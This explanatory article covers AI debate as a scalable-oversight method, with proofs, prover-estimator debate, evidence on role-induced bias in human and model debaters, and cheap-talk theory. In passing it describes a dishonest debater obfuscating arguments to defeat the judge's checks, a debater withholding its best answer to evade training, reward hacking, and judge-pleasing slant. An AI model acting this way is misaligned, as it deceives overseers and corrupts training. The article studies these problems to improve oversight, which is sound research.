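# How Debaters' Role-Induced Biases Affect What a Judge Can Learn from AI Debate

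## How AI debate works and what debaters are rewarded for

In AI debate, two AI models argue opposite answers to a question before a less capable judge, who picks a winner. It is an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check for themselves. For example, a company that trains a model to write software has to score the code it produces. If the code is too long or intricate for the reviewer to follow, the score ends up rewarding code that merely looks right. Debate adds a second model of similar strength and gives it a reason to look for faults. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and later versions are mostly variations on their game.

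### The game and its reward

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each debater does best by making its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In Irving and colleagues' illustration, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, rather than listing every reason for each destination. If both debaters are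 strong, the outcome of that line is evidence about the lines they left out. The debate is used for training. Once the models have learned to play, a user can take the answer given at step 2 and skip the rest.

In this original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues consider it an advantage that neither debater has to lie. In their experiments, however, they assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, to test whether honesty wins. Several later experiments also assign each debater a side. A debater that is assigned an answer has a role in a stronger sense than one that chose its answer, because it must argue for that answer regardless of what it thinks of the evidence.

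Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a one-speaker format introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judge sees two possible answers and questions a consultant, who argues for one of them, until ready to decide. The consultant's answer is assigned at random and is wrong half the time. The consultant also gets twice the space of a single debater, so that the judge reads the same amount of argument in both formats. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse makes the comparison too easy for debate. They let the consultant argue for its own answer, and in their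 debates the second model decides whether to disagree.

In the basic debate game, each debater's reward depends only on the judge's verdict. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the first debater's expected payoff as the probability that the judge accepts the claim, and the second debater's as one minus that probability, so a gain for either is an equal loss for the other. This payoff is the debaters' formal objective, meaning what the rules reward. It includes no separate reward for being right or for what happens once someone acts on the verdict, so being right benefits a debater only if it helps them win.

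### Why truth is supposed to win

The proposal therefore rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the idea, gives the example of two people arguing over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. Alice, who is honest, says that a certain small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob has to explain the green, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further lies, which must also fit the rest of the picture.

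If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues expect both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own. They treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

They also proved that, with optimal play, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE even though the judge runs only in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move, that the number of statements grows only polynomially with the length of the question, and that the judge applies a fixed checking procedure without error.

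By comparison, a polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only questions in P, and one who checks a single proposed answer can reach NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Counting primes shows how debate can go further. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some number x, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until a single number remains, which the judge tests. If x has a hundred digits, this takes about 330 halvings, while counting the primes directly is infeasible. Since Bob can expose any wrong total this way, Alice's best move is to give the right one at the start.

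### Debate in 2025 and 2026

Real models have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit that. In the obfuscated arguments problem, the dishonest debater breaks an easy question into claims so hard to check that neither side can find the false one, although both know there is one. For example, fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one interval does but cannot tell which.

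*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing the second debater's job. The first debater, the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, bets that its probability is too high or too low, and, if right, earns a reward proportional to the error. Human judgement enters in the last round. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% probability of being true, and the prover can win very little by challenging any of them.

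In equilibrium, the prover answers almost all questions correctly if it can answer the subclaims itself and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion. A correct but unstable argument loses, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept for the sake of safety. Three of them found and fixed a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version, and the corrected text dates from July 2026.

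*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice reports that two thirds of them do. Bob may object that her argument depends on too few papers, in which case she loses, or he may pick a paper to examine. If the claim is false, Alice must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a paper drawn at random from her two thirds exposes her at least one time in four. Repeating the debate makes detection nearly certain. Under these rules, honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee because the estimator's winning strategy may depend on what the prover does.

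Outside the proofs, the evidence is less settled. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not (2026)* states its main finding in its title. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask what a developer would have to show before trusting an AI research agent trained through debate. Their sketch, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), requires four things: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, good play implies mostly correct answers, the agent's answers stay mostly correct in use, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

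### When winning is not the only aim

All of these guarantees concern payoffs. A dominant strategy is the best way to earn the reward, but a debater that also cares about something else may not follow it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) say that debate relies on the models having proper incentives to debate and equal abilities, and on one of them being truthful. They doubt that real settings meet these conditions, especially the last. They propose dropping the second debater and spot-checking a single prover, which works when a few wrong intermediate answers cannot change the result, or when the source the prover consults has a suitable algebraic structure. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make the spot checks more efficient by resetting the prover to a saved state between questions, so that it cannot fit one answer to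 another.

One can also keep both debaters and ask what a judge can still learn from them when their roles give them aims or beliefs beyond winning. Human debaters usually have such aims or beliefs. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) mentions a buyer choosing between two vendors, each of whom cares about the sale itself. A language model told to defend an answer might come to believe it, or slant its statements towards what the judge seems to expect. Either would be a role-induced bias, a systematic tilt in what a debater wants, believes or says that comes from its assigned role and is not part of the formal objective. Aims outside the objective can also have other origins. For example, UK AISI's list of open problems includes a debater that withholds its best answer so that training will not reinforce it.

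Training on the formal objective may remove some of these biases. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers prompted a model to give wrong final answers and then trained it on the debate reward. Its accuracy started much lower than that of a model without that prompt but rose to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. However, a prompt is a mild source of bias, and the experiment doesn't show what happens to a bias learned in training.

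### Speakers, judges and a code change

Economists have a theory of what a listener can learn from people who know more and want something different. The following example introduces its terms. A software team has a code change that is too large for its reviewer to read. The reviewer acts as judge, and the question can be graded (how likely is the change to fail, on a scale from 0 to 1?) or yes-or-no (is it safe to deploy?). Two debaters, Alice and Bob, have studied the change and know the answer. Alice's job is to defend the change, and Bob's is to attack it.

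Alice and Bob are the speakers. The judge starts with a prior belief, held before anyone speaks, for example that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A speaker's strategy specifies what to say for each possible truth, and the judge's strategy specifies what to conclude from each possible set of messages. In an equilibrium, no speaker can gain by changing only their own strategy, and the judge draws the best conclusion that the speakers' strategies allow. This makes the judge hard to fool. If Alice would call the change safe in every case, hearing her say so doesn't change the judge's belief. An equilibrium in which no message changes the judge's belief is called babbling. At the other extreme is full revelation, where the judge ends up knowing everything relevant that the speakers know.

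How much a judge can learn from a debate depends heavily on whether the judge can check anything. Cheap talk means messages that the speaker can send freely and the listener cannot verify. In OpenAI's cat-or-dog game, everything the players say is cheap talk, but each player may also reveal one pixel of the picture, and the pixel is always genuine. In the code change example, Alice's assurance that she has considered every risk is cheap talk. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a similar dispute that narrows down to which version of a library the production system runs, which the judge can look up. The PSPACE theorem depends on evidence the judge can verify, since its judge can always check the last step. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden.

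Information loss measures how much worse the judge's answer is than it would be under full revelation. For the graded question, the judge gives an estimate a of the true probability of failure, θ. The loss is the expected value of (a − θ)² minus its value under full revelation, which is zero here because the speakers know θ exactly. If all values of θ are equally likely, a judge who learns nothing does best to answer 1/2, and the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the judge reliably learns one bit, whether θ is above or below 1/2, the best answers are 3/4 and 1/4, and the loss falls by three quarters to 1/48, or about 0.021.

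For the yes-or-no question, let D be the probability that the judge approves a safe change minus the probability that the judge approves an unsafe one. The information loss is 1 − D. It is 0 when the verdict is always correct and 1 when the verdict does not depend on the truth. If 95 per cent of changes are safe, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 95 per cent but an information loss of 1, having learned nothing from the debate. When safe and unsafe changes are equally common, accuracy equals (1 + D)/2, so a judge who is right three times in four has an information loss of one half.

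## How an assigned role biases a speaker

Alice has to defend the code change, so she will argue that it is safe whatever she thinks of it. This alone does not mean that her role has biased her, because the rules reward winning, and any debater who wanted only to win would argue the same way in her position. A role-induced bias is something the role adds to the incentive to win. For example, Alice might come to care what the judge believes about the change, or sincerely misread the test results.

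### Telling a bias from the incentive to win

To isolate the bias, hold the debater, the question and the evidence fixed and change only the role. Then observe something that has no effect on the debater's chance of winning, such as its answer to a private question or its choice between two arguments that would win equally often. If x is the quantity observed and s is the evidence, the bias that comes with role r is

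E[x | s, r] − E[x | s, no role].

Suppose Alice privately puts the probability of failure at 0.2, while a copy of her that read the same material without a role puts it at 0.3. Her role has then lowered her private estimate by 0.1. If both privately put it at 0.3 but Alice tells the judge 0.1, she may just be trying to win.

Experimenters often have no role-free copy of a speaker, so they compare the two sides with each other. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, explains why this works even when nobody knows the right answer. If chance decides who argues which side, and the two groups still give different odds on the same event, at least one group must be wrong. The gap does not show which group is wrong or measure any bias that both sides share. If Alice and Bob both shift their answers towards what the judge expects, the difference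 between them may be zero.

Applied to a language model, "belief" and "preference" describe patterns in what it does. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures stated beliefs by the model's answers to direct questions, and behaviour by the actions it chooses in a task, such as which tool it calls. The paper leaves open what the model represents internally.

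### Four kinds of bias

A role may change which conclusion the debater wants the judge to reach. On the graded question, the judge does best when the estimate a equals the true probability of failure, θ. After defending the change, Alice may want a lower estimate for its own sake, even when a higher one would be just as likely to win her the debate. Economists model this as a shift of size b, the bias size, which is the distance between the answer a speaker wants the judge to reach and the answer that is best for the judge. Alice's payoff contains a term such as −(a − (θ − b))², which is largest when a = θ − b. With θ = 0.3 and b = 0.1, she wants the judge to estimate 0.2. Bob may have the opposite bias and want 0.4.

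A role can also change what the debater believes. Alice may want the judge to get the right answer and yet read evidence for 0.3 as evidence for 0.2. The error is then in her information, and her payoff is not shifted. The judge may not be able to tell whether her belief or her preference has changed, because she argues for 0.2 in both cases, but the remedies differ. If only her preference has changed, she still knows that the answer is 0.3, and a reward for accuracy might get her to say so. If her belief has changed, she would answer 0.2 even with that reward.

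Suppose Alice always reads the evidence 0.1 too low and reports what she believes. A judge who knows this can add 0.1 back. But if Alice learns that the judge does this, she will think the correction is a mistake and have the same reason to exaggerate as a speaker with b = 0.1. A coarser misreading is worse for the judge. If Alice thinks all changes with a failure probability below 0.3 are equally safe, she can't tell the judge whether the probability is 0.05 or 0.25, because she doesn't know.

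The third possibility is a wish to please the judge or to look right. Let m be the answer Alice reports and μ the answer the judge seems to expect. A term such as −c(m − μ)² in her payoff, where c is the strength of the wish, pulls her report towards μ. If she gives accuracy equal weight and the judge expects 0.5, she will report 0.4 when the truth is 0.3 and 0.6 when it is 0.7. Unlike a fixed shift b, this bias changes direction depending on the truth, and it can pull Alice and Bob the same way. In a debate it is easy to confuse with the incentive to win, since judges may favour arguments they already agree with. The pull towards μ counts as a bias only to the extent that it would remain if pleasing the judge didn't help her win.

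Finally, training may have made the debater reluctant to lie. This is one form of lying cost, which is whatever a speaker loses by misreporting. A simple version subtracts k(m − θ)² from the payoff, so a larger misstatement reduces the payoff more. This is a borderline case of role-induced bias, because the reluctance comes from training but the role determines when it matters. A model defending a true claim can say what it believes and lose nothing, but the same model defending a false claim may hold back arguments that would help it win. Unlike the other three biases, this one will often help the judge.

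The four can interact. A reluctant liar avoids saying things it believes to be false, so its reluctance depends on its own estimate of θ. A debater that has come to believe its side can therefore repeat a false claim without hesitation, and its reluctance to lie no longer protects the judge.

### Two hard cases

A lawyer can plead forcefully for a client they privately think is guilty without having any role-induced bias. But if, after some weeks on the case, the lawyer would bet on an acquittal at odds that an uninvolved colleague with the same file would refuse, the role has changed the lawyer's belief. This is a bias even if the lawyer is sincere. The belief must have formed after the lawyer took the role, however, and lawyers partly choose whom to represent, so some may already have believed the client when they took the case. Surveys of practising lawyers therefore can't settle whether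 the role caused the belief, which is why Spamann relies on random assignment.

The other case, which Carro and colleagues have studied, is a model that has to argue for a side it considers false. Suppose it gives the claim "this change is safe" a 10 per cent probability and must defend it. It will misstate its belief in its speeches because it is rewarded for winning. If it still answers 10 per cent in private, its belief has not changed, but if it answers 30 per cent after writing its own speech, with no new evidence, its belief has moved towards its role. If it argues less well than it could and avoids the false statements that would help it most, the likely cause is a reluctance to lie.

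A leaning that a model shows in every role is not role-induced, even if it is strong. For example, a model might favour one political party whether it argues for a tax cut, argues against it, or answers a question about it. In a debate, such a leaning may add to the role's effect on one side and offset it on the other.

### What a small role term can decide

Suppose Alice mostly wants to win but also has a slight bias of one of these kinds. Her payoff from using argument m is

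U(m) = p(m) + λ r(m),

where p(m) is her probability of winning with that argument, r(m) is the role term, and λ is a small positive number that gives the role term its weight. The role term can stand for a preference over the judge's conclusion, a wish to please, or a lying cost (with a minus sign). A changed belief enters differently. It distorts Alice's estimates of p(m) and r(m), for instance by making her too confident that a claim will hold up if the judge checks it.

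Suppose the true probability that the change will fail is 0.2, the judge only has to decide whether it is safe enough to deploy, and Alice has three arguments. The estimates are those of a judge who takes each argument at face value.

| Argument | Chance of winning | Judge's estimate of failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The change passed a broad set of tests | 60% | 0.20 |
| The change is only a few lines long | 60% | 0.10 |
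| The last ten changes caused no trouble | 55% | 0.05 |

Alice is equally likely to win with either of the first two arguments, so if she cares only about winning, the theory does not predict which she will use. Suppose she also slightly prefers lower estimates, so that r(m) is minus the judge's estimate. With λ = 0.1, the test argument is worth 0.58 to her, the argument about length 0.59, and the argument about past changes 0.545. She argues from length, and the judge's estimate is half the correct value. If r(m) instead represents a reluctance to mislead, she uses the test argument and the judge's estimate is correct.

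When two arguments win equally often, Alice's payoffs from them differ by λ times the difference in r, so she uses the one with the higher r whether λ is 0.1 or 0.0001. The size of λ matters only when she would have to give up some chance of winning to get a higher r. If the best arguments win more often than all others by at least δ, and r varies by at most R across all arguments, then she still uses one of the best arguments for any λ below δ/R. A small role term therefore has a limited effect on the verdict, but it can fully determine which of the winning arguments she uses.

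Exact ties may be rare, but near ties have the same effect, and they are likely when one side is almost certain to win or when the judge gives a yes-or-no answer to a nuanced question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a correct verdict does not determine what else the arguments convey. Training also does little to resolve ties. If two arguments earn the same average reward, training on that reward does not favor either one, so a preference the model already had can survive.

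A judge who knows Alice's role term can allow for the slant in her arguments. How much the judge can then learn from them depends on the kind and size of the bias, so it helps to know which kinds occur in practice.

### Self-persuasion at debating tournaments

The best evidence that arguing for a side changes beliefs comes from competitive debating, where organisers routinely assign sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports field experiments at four international tournaments. The data cover 19 motions and 473 debaters from 58 countries. Two tournaments took place in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019, and the other two, organised from Amsterdam and London, took place online in 2020 and 2021.

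In each round, two teams of two argue for the motion (the proposition) and two teams argue against it (the opposition). They learn the motion 15 minutes before the start and may not research it. The debaters filled in one survey after this preparation, just before anyone spoke, and another after the hour-long debate, before they heard the result. Each survey had up to three main measures:

- Factual beliefs: how likely is it that some statement convenient for one side is true? For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of UK respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.
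- Confidence: how likely is it that the proposition will win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms? The question leaves out the debater's own room, so it measures the perceived strength of the case and not of the speaker.
- Attitudes: how should the researchers divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one that favours a side of the motion?

For the two questions about probabilities, debaters' chance of winning a prize was 1 − (R − r/100)², where r is the reported percentage and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who believes a statement with 60 per cent probability has a 76 per cent chance of the prize when reporting 60 and a 72 per cent chance when reporting 80, so exaggerating for one's own side reduces a debater's expected winnings.

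At the start of the tournament, before anyone had a side, the future proposition and opposition debaters gave the same average answers on facts, but after fifteen minutes of preparation their averages differed. The table gives the difference between the two groups. A positive number means that each side leaned towards its own position. The last column comes from an earlier working paper, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2019), which used only the Munich and Rotterdam data.

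| Measure | Before the debate | After the debate | 2019 version, before the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 points | 5.1 points | 0.22 standard deviations |
| Confidence | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online only) | 4.5 points |
| Charity choice, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps | 0.31 steps |

The published gaps in factual beliefs and confidence before the debate are 0.26 and 0.23 standard deviations, close to those in the working paper. The main change is in the charity donations, where the 2019 paper reported a statistically significant shift and described it as moral self-persuasion. With all four tournaments included, the effect before the debate is small and not significant, because it is absent from the online data. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters paid less attention to this question, which was the last and most complicated in the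 survey. They still find a significant effect on donations after the debate.

The evidence is therefore stronger for a changed belief than for a changed preference. Of the three questions, the charity question comes closest to measuring what a debater wants, but it concerns a good cause, not the judge's conclusion. The prize results also suggest that beliefs changed. At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly set the prize at €5 or €50. If debaters knew the right answer but misreported it out of loyalty to their side, the larger prize should have reduced the misreporting. The gap in factual beliefs stayed at about 8 points. The gap in confidence fell from 9 to 5, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish this from chance.

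Hearing the other side didn't remove the gap between the assigned sides either. The debaters had listened, since the number of opposing arguments they could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The debate also narrowed the gap linked to debaters' own politics. On the factual questions, those whose politics matched the proposition leaned towards it by 4.6 points before the debate and only 1.4 afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the gap between assigned sides persists because debaters spend the hour rehearsing their own side. At the online tournaments, most of the assigned side's effect on factual beliefs remained at the end of the preliminary rounds on the second day.

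These effects are modest. Across the three measures, they average about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory experiments, where researchers may have picked topics that provoke stronger reactions and journals may have favoured large results. Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs, compared with 10 for the rest, but their confidence was just as biased. The effect also varied a lot by motion. On hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

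This variation matters for a judge who hopes to correct for the bias. The researchers asked adjudicators at the online tournaments to predict how each side would answer. The adjudicators predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs and 7.7 points in confidence, compared with actual gaps of 7.8 and 7.2. But their predictions for individual motions correlated with the actual gaps at only about 0.4. An experienced judge may therefore know roughly how biased debaters are on average but not how biased they are on the question at hand.

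Part of the explanation is that people prepare one-sidedly and then forget to allow for it. Before the debate, debaters had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounts for 44 per cent of the effect on confidence but only 14 per cent of the effect on factual beliefs. The working paper had attributed about half of the effect to it.

Debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side also received slightly higher scores, though the evidence for this is weak. If belief does help a speaker persuade, rewarding wins could encourage the bias. Training AI debaters to win might then strengthen the beliefs their assigned roles cause instead of removing them. The tournament data can't show whether this happens in models.

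### Mock courts

The bias from an assigned role may persist after the role ends. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) tested this with 149 students in Bonn. Each student acted as an intern for either the prosecution or the defence in a case about money stolen from a company safe, read the evidence, and spent 20 minutes sketching a pleading. After the role ended, the students predicted how a real German court had ruled on the same file, earning €5 for a correct answer. Of those who had worked for the prosecution, 64 per cent predicted a conviction, compared with 50 per cent of those who had worked for the defence.

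In a second experiment with 92 students, the prize was €100, paid in one case out of ten. The students took almost twice as long to decide, but the gap was about the same size (56 versus 40 per cent). Neither result is strong on its own. The first is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and the second is not significant even in a one-sided test (p = 0.07). They are more convincing taken together and alongside the tournament results, which agree with them.

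Engel and Glöckner also looked at how the bias works. The students rated the same kinds of evidence twice on a scale from −500 to 500, first in unrelated everyday stories before the case and again at the end. In the first experiment, the prosecution's interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for innocence by 125 points on average, and the defence's interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for guilt by 55. Ratings of evidence for their own side barely changed. The students read the evidence against their side but gave it less weight, and differences in what they looked up did not explain the effect of the role.

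A judge will find this kind of bias harder to correct for than a fixed shift, because its size depends on how much unwelcome evidence there was, which the judge may not know. Giving speakers time to think may reduce the bias. In both experiments, only the faster half of the students showed a clear bias. But students who were less biased to begin with may simply have taken longer, and Engel and Glöckner do not claim to know which explanation is right.

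Legal training does not seem to protect people from the bias of an assigned role. Spamann had 391 law students simulate arguments in a Supreme Court case on insider trading in groups of three, with one student on each side and one acting as a justice. Afterwards, 50 per cent of those who had argued for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with 20 per cent of those who had argued for the respondent. The justices fell in between at 40 per cent. Most of the students had received their roles no more than about 40 minutes earlier.

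In the last two semesters, Spamann also showed half the students a reminder to answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 points in the classes and groups without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. In an earlier experiment that Spamann cites, Babcock and colleagues eliminated a similar bias by having people write down the weaknesses of their own case.

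A gap of 30 points could mean that every student moved by 30 points, but as Spamann notes, it would also fit a group in which 70 per cent had no bias and the rest always backed their own side. A judge can subtract a bias that all speakers share, but if only some speakers are biased, the judge first has to work out whether the speaker is one of them.

### Confidence and belief in language models

Language models have learned from human text, so they might persuade themselves in the same way. The most direct evidence from debates is about how sure they are of winning, rather than whether they persuade themselves. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates among ten models on six policy motions. After each of its speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory.

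The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches, which the models wrote without seeing their opponent's case, and 83.3 after the closing speeches. One side must lose, so the two bets in a debate should add up to about 100, but in 61.7 per cent of the debates both models ended at 75 or higher. The rise in the average is also a sign of error, because new arguments should make some debaters more confident and others less, and the average across both sides should stay at 50.

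Some debaters may have had good reason to think they were better than their opponents, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself. The average bet still rose, from 64.1 to 75.2. Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent removed most of the overconfidence, but the average bet still rose from 50.0 to 57.1 by the end of the debate.

However, a debater's confidence in winning can differ from its belief in the position. A model may expect to successfully defend a claim it is sure is false, or to lose to a better speaker while defending one it thinks is true. The tournament researchers asked debaters about other rooms to separate confidence from belief, but Prasad and Nguyen's bets don't separate them. The bets may also reflect a general tendency to overrate one's own work, whichever side a model argues. The result shows that debaters can misjudge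 p(m), their chance of winning with a given argument, but not that they misjudge the question the judge has to answer.

Geng and colleagues measured belief more directly. They paired models from different families on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, such as whether to comply with a borderline request. Each model stated its view, took a side and debated the other model for up to ten rounds, then answered the original question again. GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7 per cent of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. Claude's behaviour changed more often than its stated belief, with different choices in 40 per cent of cases.

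These shifts are large, but they have at least two possible causes, which the design does not separate. A model may come to believe the side it argues, which would be a role-induced bias, or its opponent may persuade it, which could be a reasonable response to a good argument. On average, the models moved away from their initial view, as one would expect if a model started out defending its own opinion and its opponent changed its mind. Geng and colleagues also found that models sometimes changed their views after only reading about a political topic. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 13.5 per cent of these cases, although the questions differed from those in the debates.

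Other work suggests that models may not share the human bias. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to process information so as to reach a conclusion one wants. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, without personas, the materials from four political experiments on people. In one of these experiments, participants who expected to have to justify their party affiliation followed their party's line more closely. The researchers compared the pattern of the models' answers across conditions with the human pattern, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for perfect agreement and is about 0 when the two are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.53, and most were below 0.3. The researchers conclude that models without a persona do not reproduce human motivated reasoning.

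The finding has gaps. In 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study, the model gave too few usable answers in at least one condition for a fair comparison. The experiments also relied on loyalties, such as party membership, that a model without a persona has no reason to have, whereas a debater's instructions give it a side. Pate and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models with an assigned persona did behave in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. Their result is a reason not to assume that human effect sizes apply to models, but it is weak evidence about how a model behaves once it has a role.

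Older work shows that a role can affect a model's tone and also make it give wrong answers to questions it can otherwise get right. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) told models to answer as a particular kind of person and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. In ChatGPT-3.5, 80 per cent of the 19 personas lowered accuracy on at least one set. Average accuracy was 33 per cent lower with the persona of a physically disabled person than with that of an able-bodied person. Instructions not to rely on stereotypes had little effect. These models are long out of date, and the personas were social identities rather than sides in a debate.

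A debater's bias may also depend on how it gets its role. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports humanlike patterns of cognitive consistency in GPT-4o and finds that free choice affects their strength. If the same is true of debaters, a model that picks its own answer, as in Irving and colleagues' original game, may be more or less biased than one that has to defend an assigned answer.

The tournament design would be easy to repeat with models. An experimenter could assign the sides at random, let each model prepare, and then, before it sees anything from its opponent, ask it how likely the claim is to be true. A copy that prepared without a side would provide the neutral comparison that human studies often lack. Neither Prasad and Nguyen nor Geng and colleagues measured this, so their results do not show how far a model's belief moves towards its assigned side before the debate begins.

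## What one biased speaker can tell a judge

The simplest case has one speaker and a judge who knows exactly how biased that speaker is. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a judge can learn when the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying. Suppose only Bob, who attacks the code change, speaks to the judge. His role makes him prefer high estimates, so when the true probability of failure is θ, he wants the judge to estimate θ + b. Economists usually write the model with an upward bias like Bob's. Alice's case is the same with high and low swapped.

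### The model

1. Every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bob sees θ and the judge does not.
2. Bob sends a message, which is cheap talk.
3. The judge gives an estimate a.

The judge's payoff is −(a − θ)² and Bob's is −(a − (θ + b))². Both know b and the rules, and Bob cannot commit in advance to a way of reporting. His payoff has no term for winning, so the model isolates one kind of role-induced bias, a shift in the conclusion the speaker wants the judge to reach.

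With squared errors, the judge's best estimate after a message is the average of all the values of θ for which Bob would send it. Bob prefers whichever of the judge's possible estimates is closest to θ + b. The rest of the model follows from these two facts.

### Why full revelation fails

Let b = 0.04 and θ = 0.30, and suppose the judge could always work out θ from what Bob says. Then there is some message that Bob would send if θ were 0.34. Bob wants the judge to conclude 0.34, so he will send that message now, and the judge will be wrong. Subtracting 0.04 from Bob's number doesn't help, because if Bob expects the judge to do that, he says 0.38. The same argument works for any b above 0.

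It also limits how finely the judge can distinguish between cases. Let a₁ and a₂ be two neighbouring estimates that the judge might reach, with a₁ the lower. Bob is indifferent between them when his ideal, θ + b, lies halfway between, which happens at θ = (a₁ + a₂)/2 − b. He brings about a₁ only when θ is below that point. Since a₁ is an average of such values, it must also be below that point or equal to it, so

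a₁ ≤ (a₁ + a₂)/2 − b, which means a₂ − a₁ ≥ 2b.

With b = 0.04, the judge's possible estimates are at least 0.08 apart, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. In every equilibrium, Bob in effect divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which one contains θ. He can do this with a phrase like "fairly risky", as long as the judge knows which values of θ would lead him to use it.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form for a much wider class of payoffs and priors. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct version, so the theorem still holds.

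### Why each interval is longer than the last

Call the boundaries between intervals t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0 and t_N = 1 at the ends of the scale. When the judge learns that θ lies in an interval, the best estimate is its midpoint. If θ is exactly at the boundary t_j, Bob must be indifferent between the estimates on either side. Otherwise he would also strictly prefer one of them for values slightly across the boundary, and the boundary would move. This gives the boundary condition

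t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1})/2,

where a_j is the midpoint of the interval below the boundary and a_{j+1} the midpoint of the interval above it. Bob's ideal at the boundary is b higher than the boundary itself, so the upper midpoint must be 2b further from the boundary than the lower one. A midpoint is half an interval away from the boundary, so the upper interval must be 4b longer than the lower one.

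If the first interval has length ℓ, the others have lengths ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on. The N intervals together must cover the whole scale:

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The first interval must have a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. For b = 0.04, N(N − 1) must be below 12.5, so there can be at most four intervals (4 × 3 = 12). Once b reaches 0.25, even two intervals are impossible, so Bob can tell the judge nothing.

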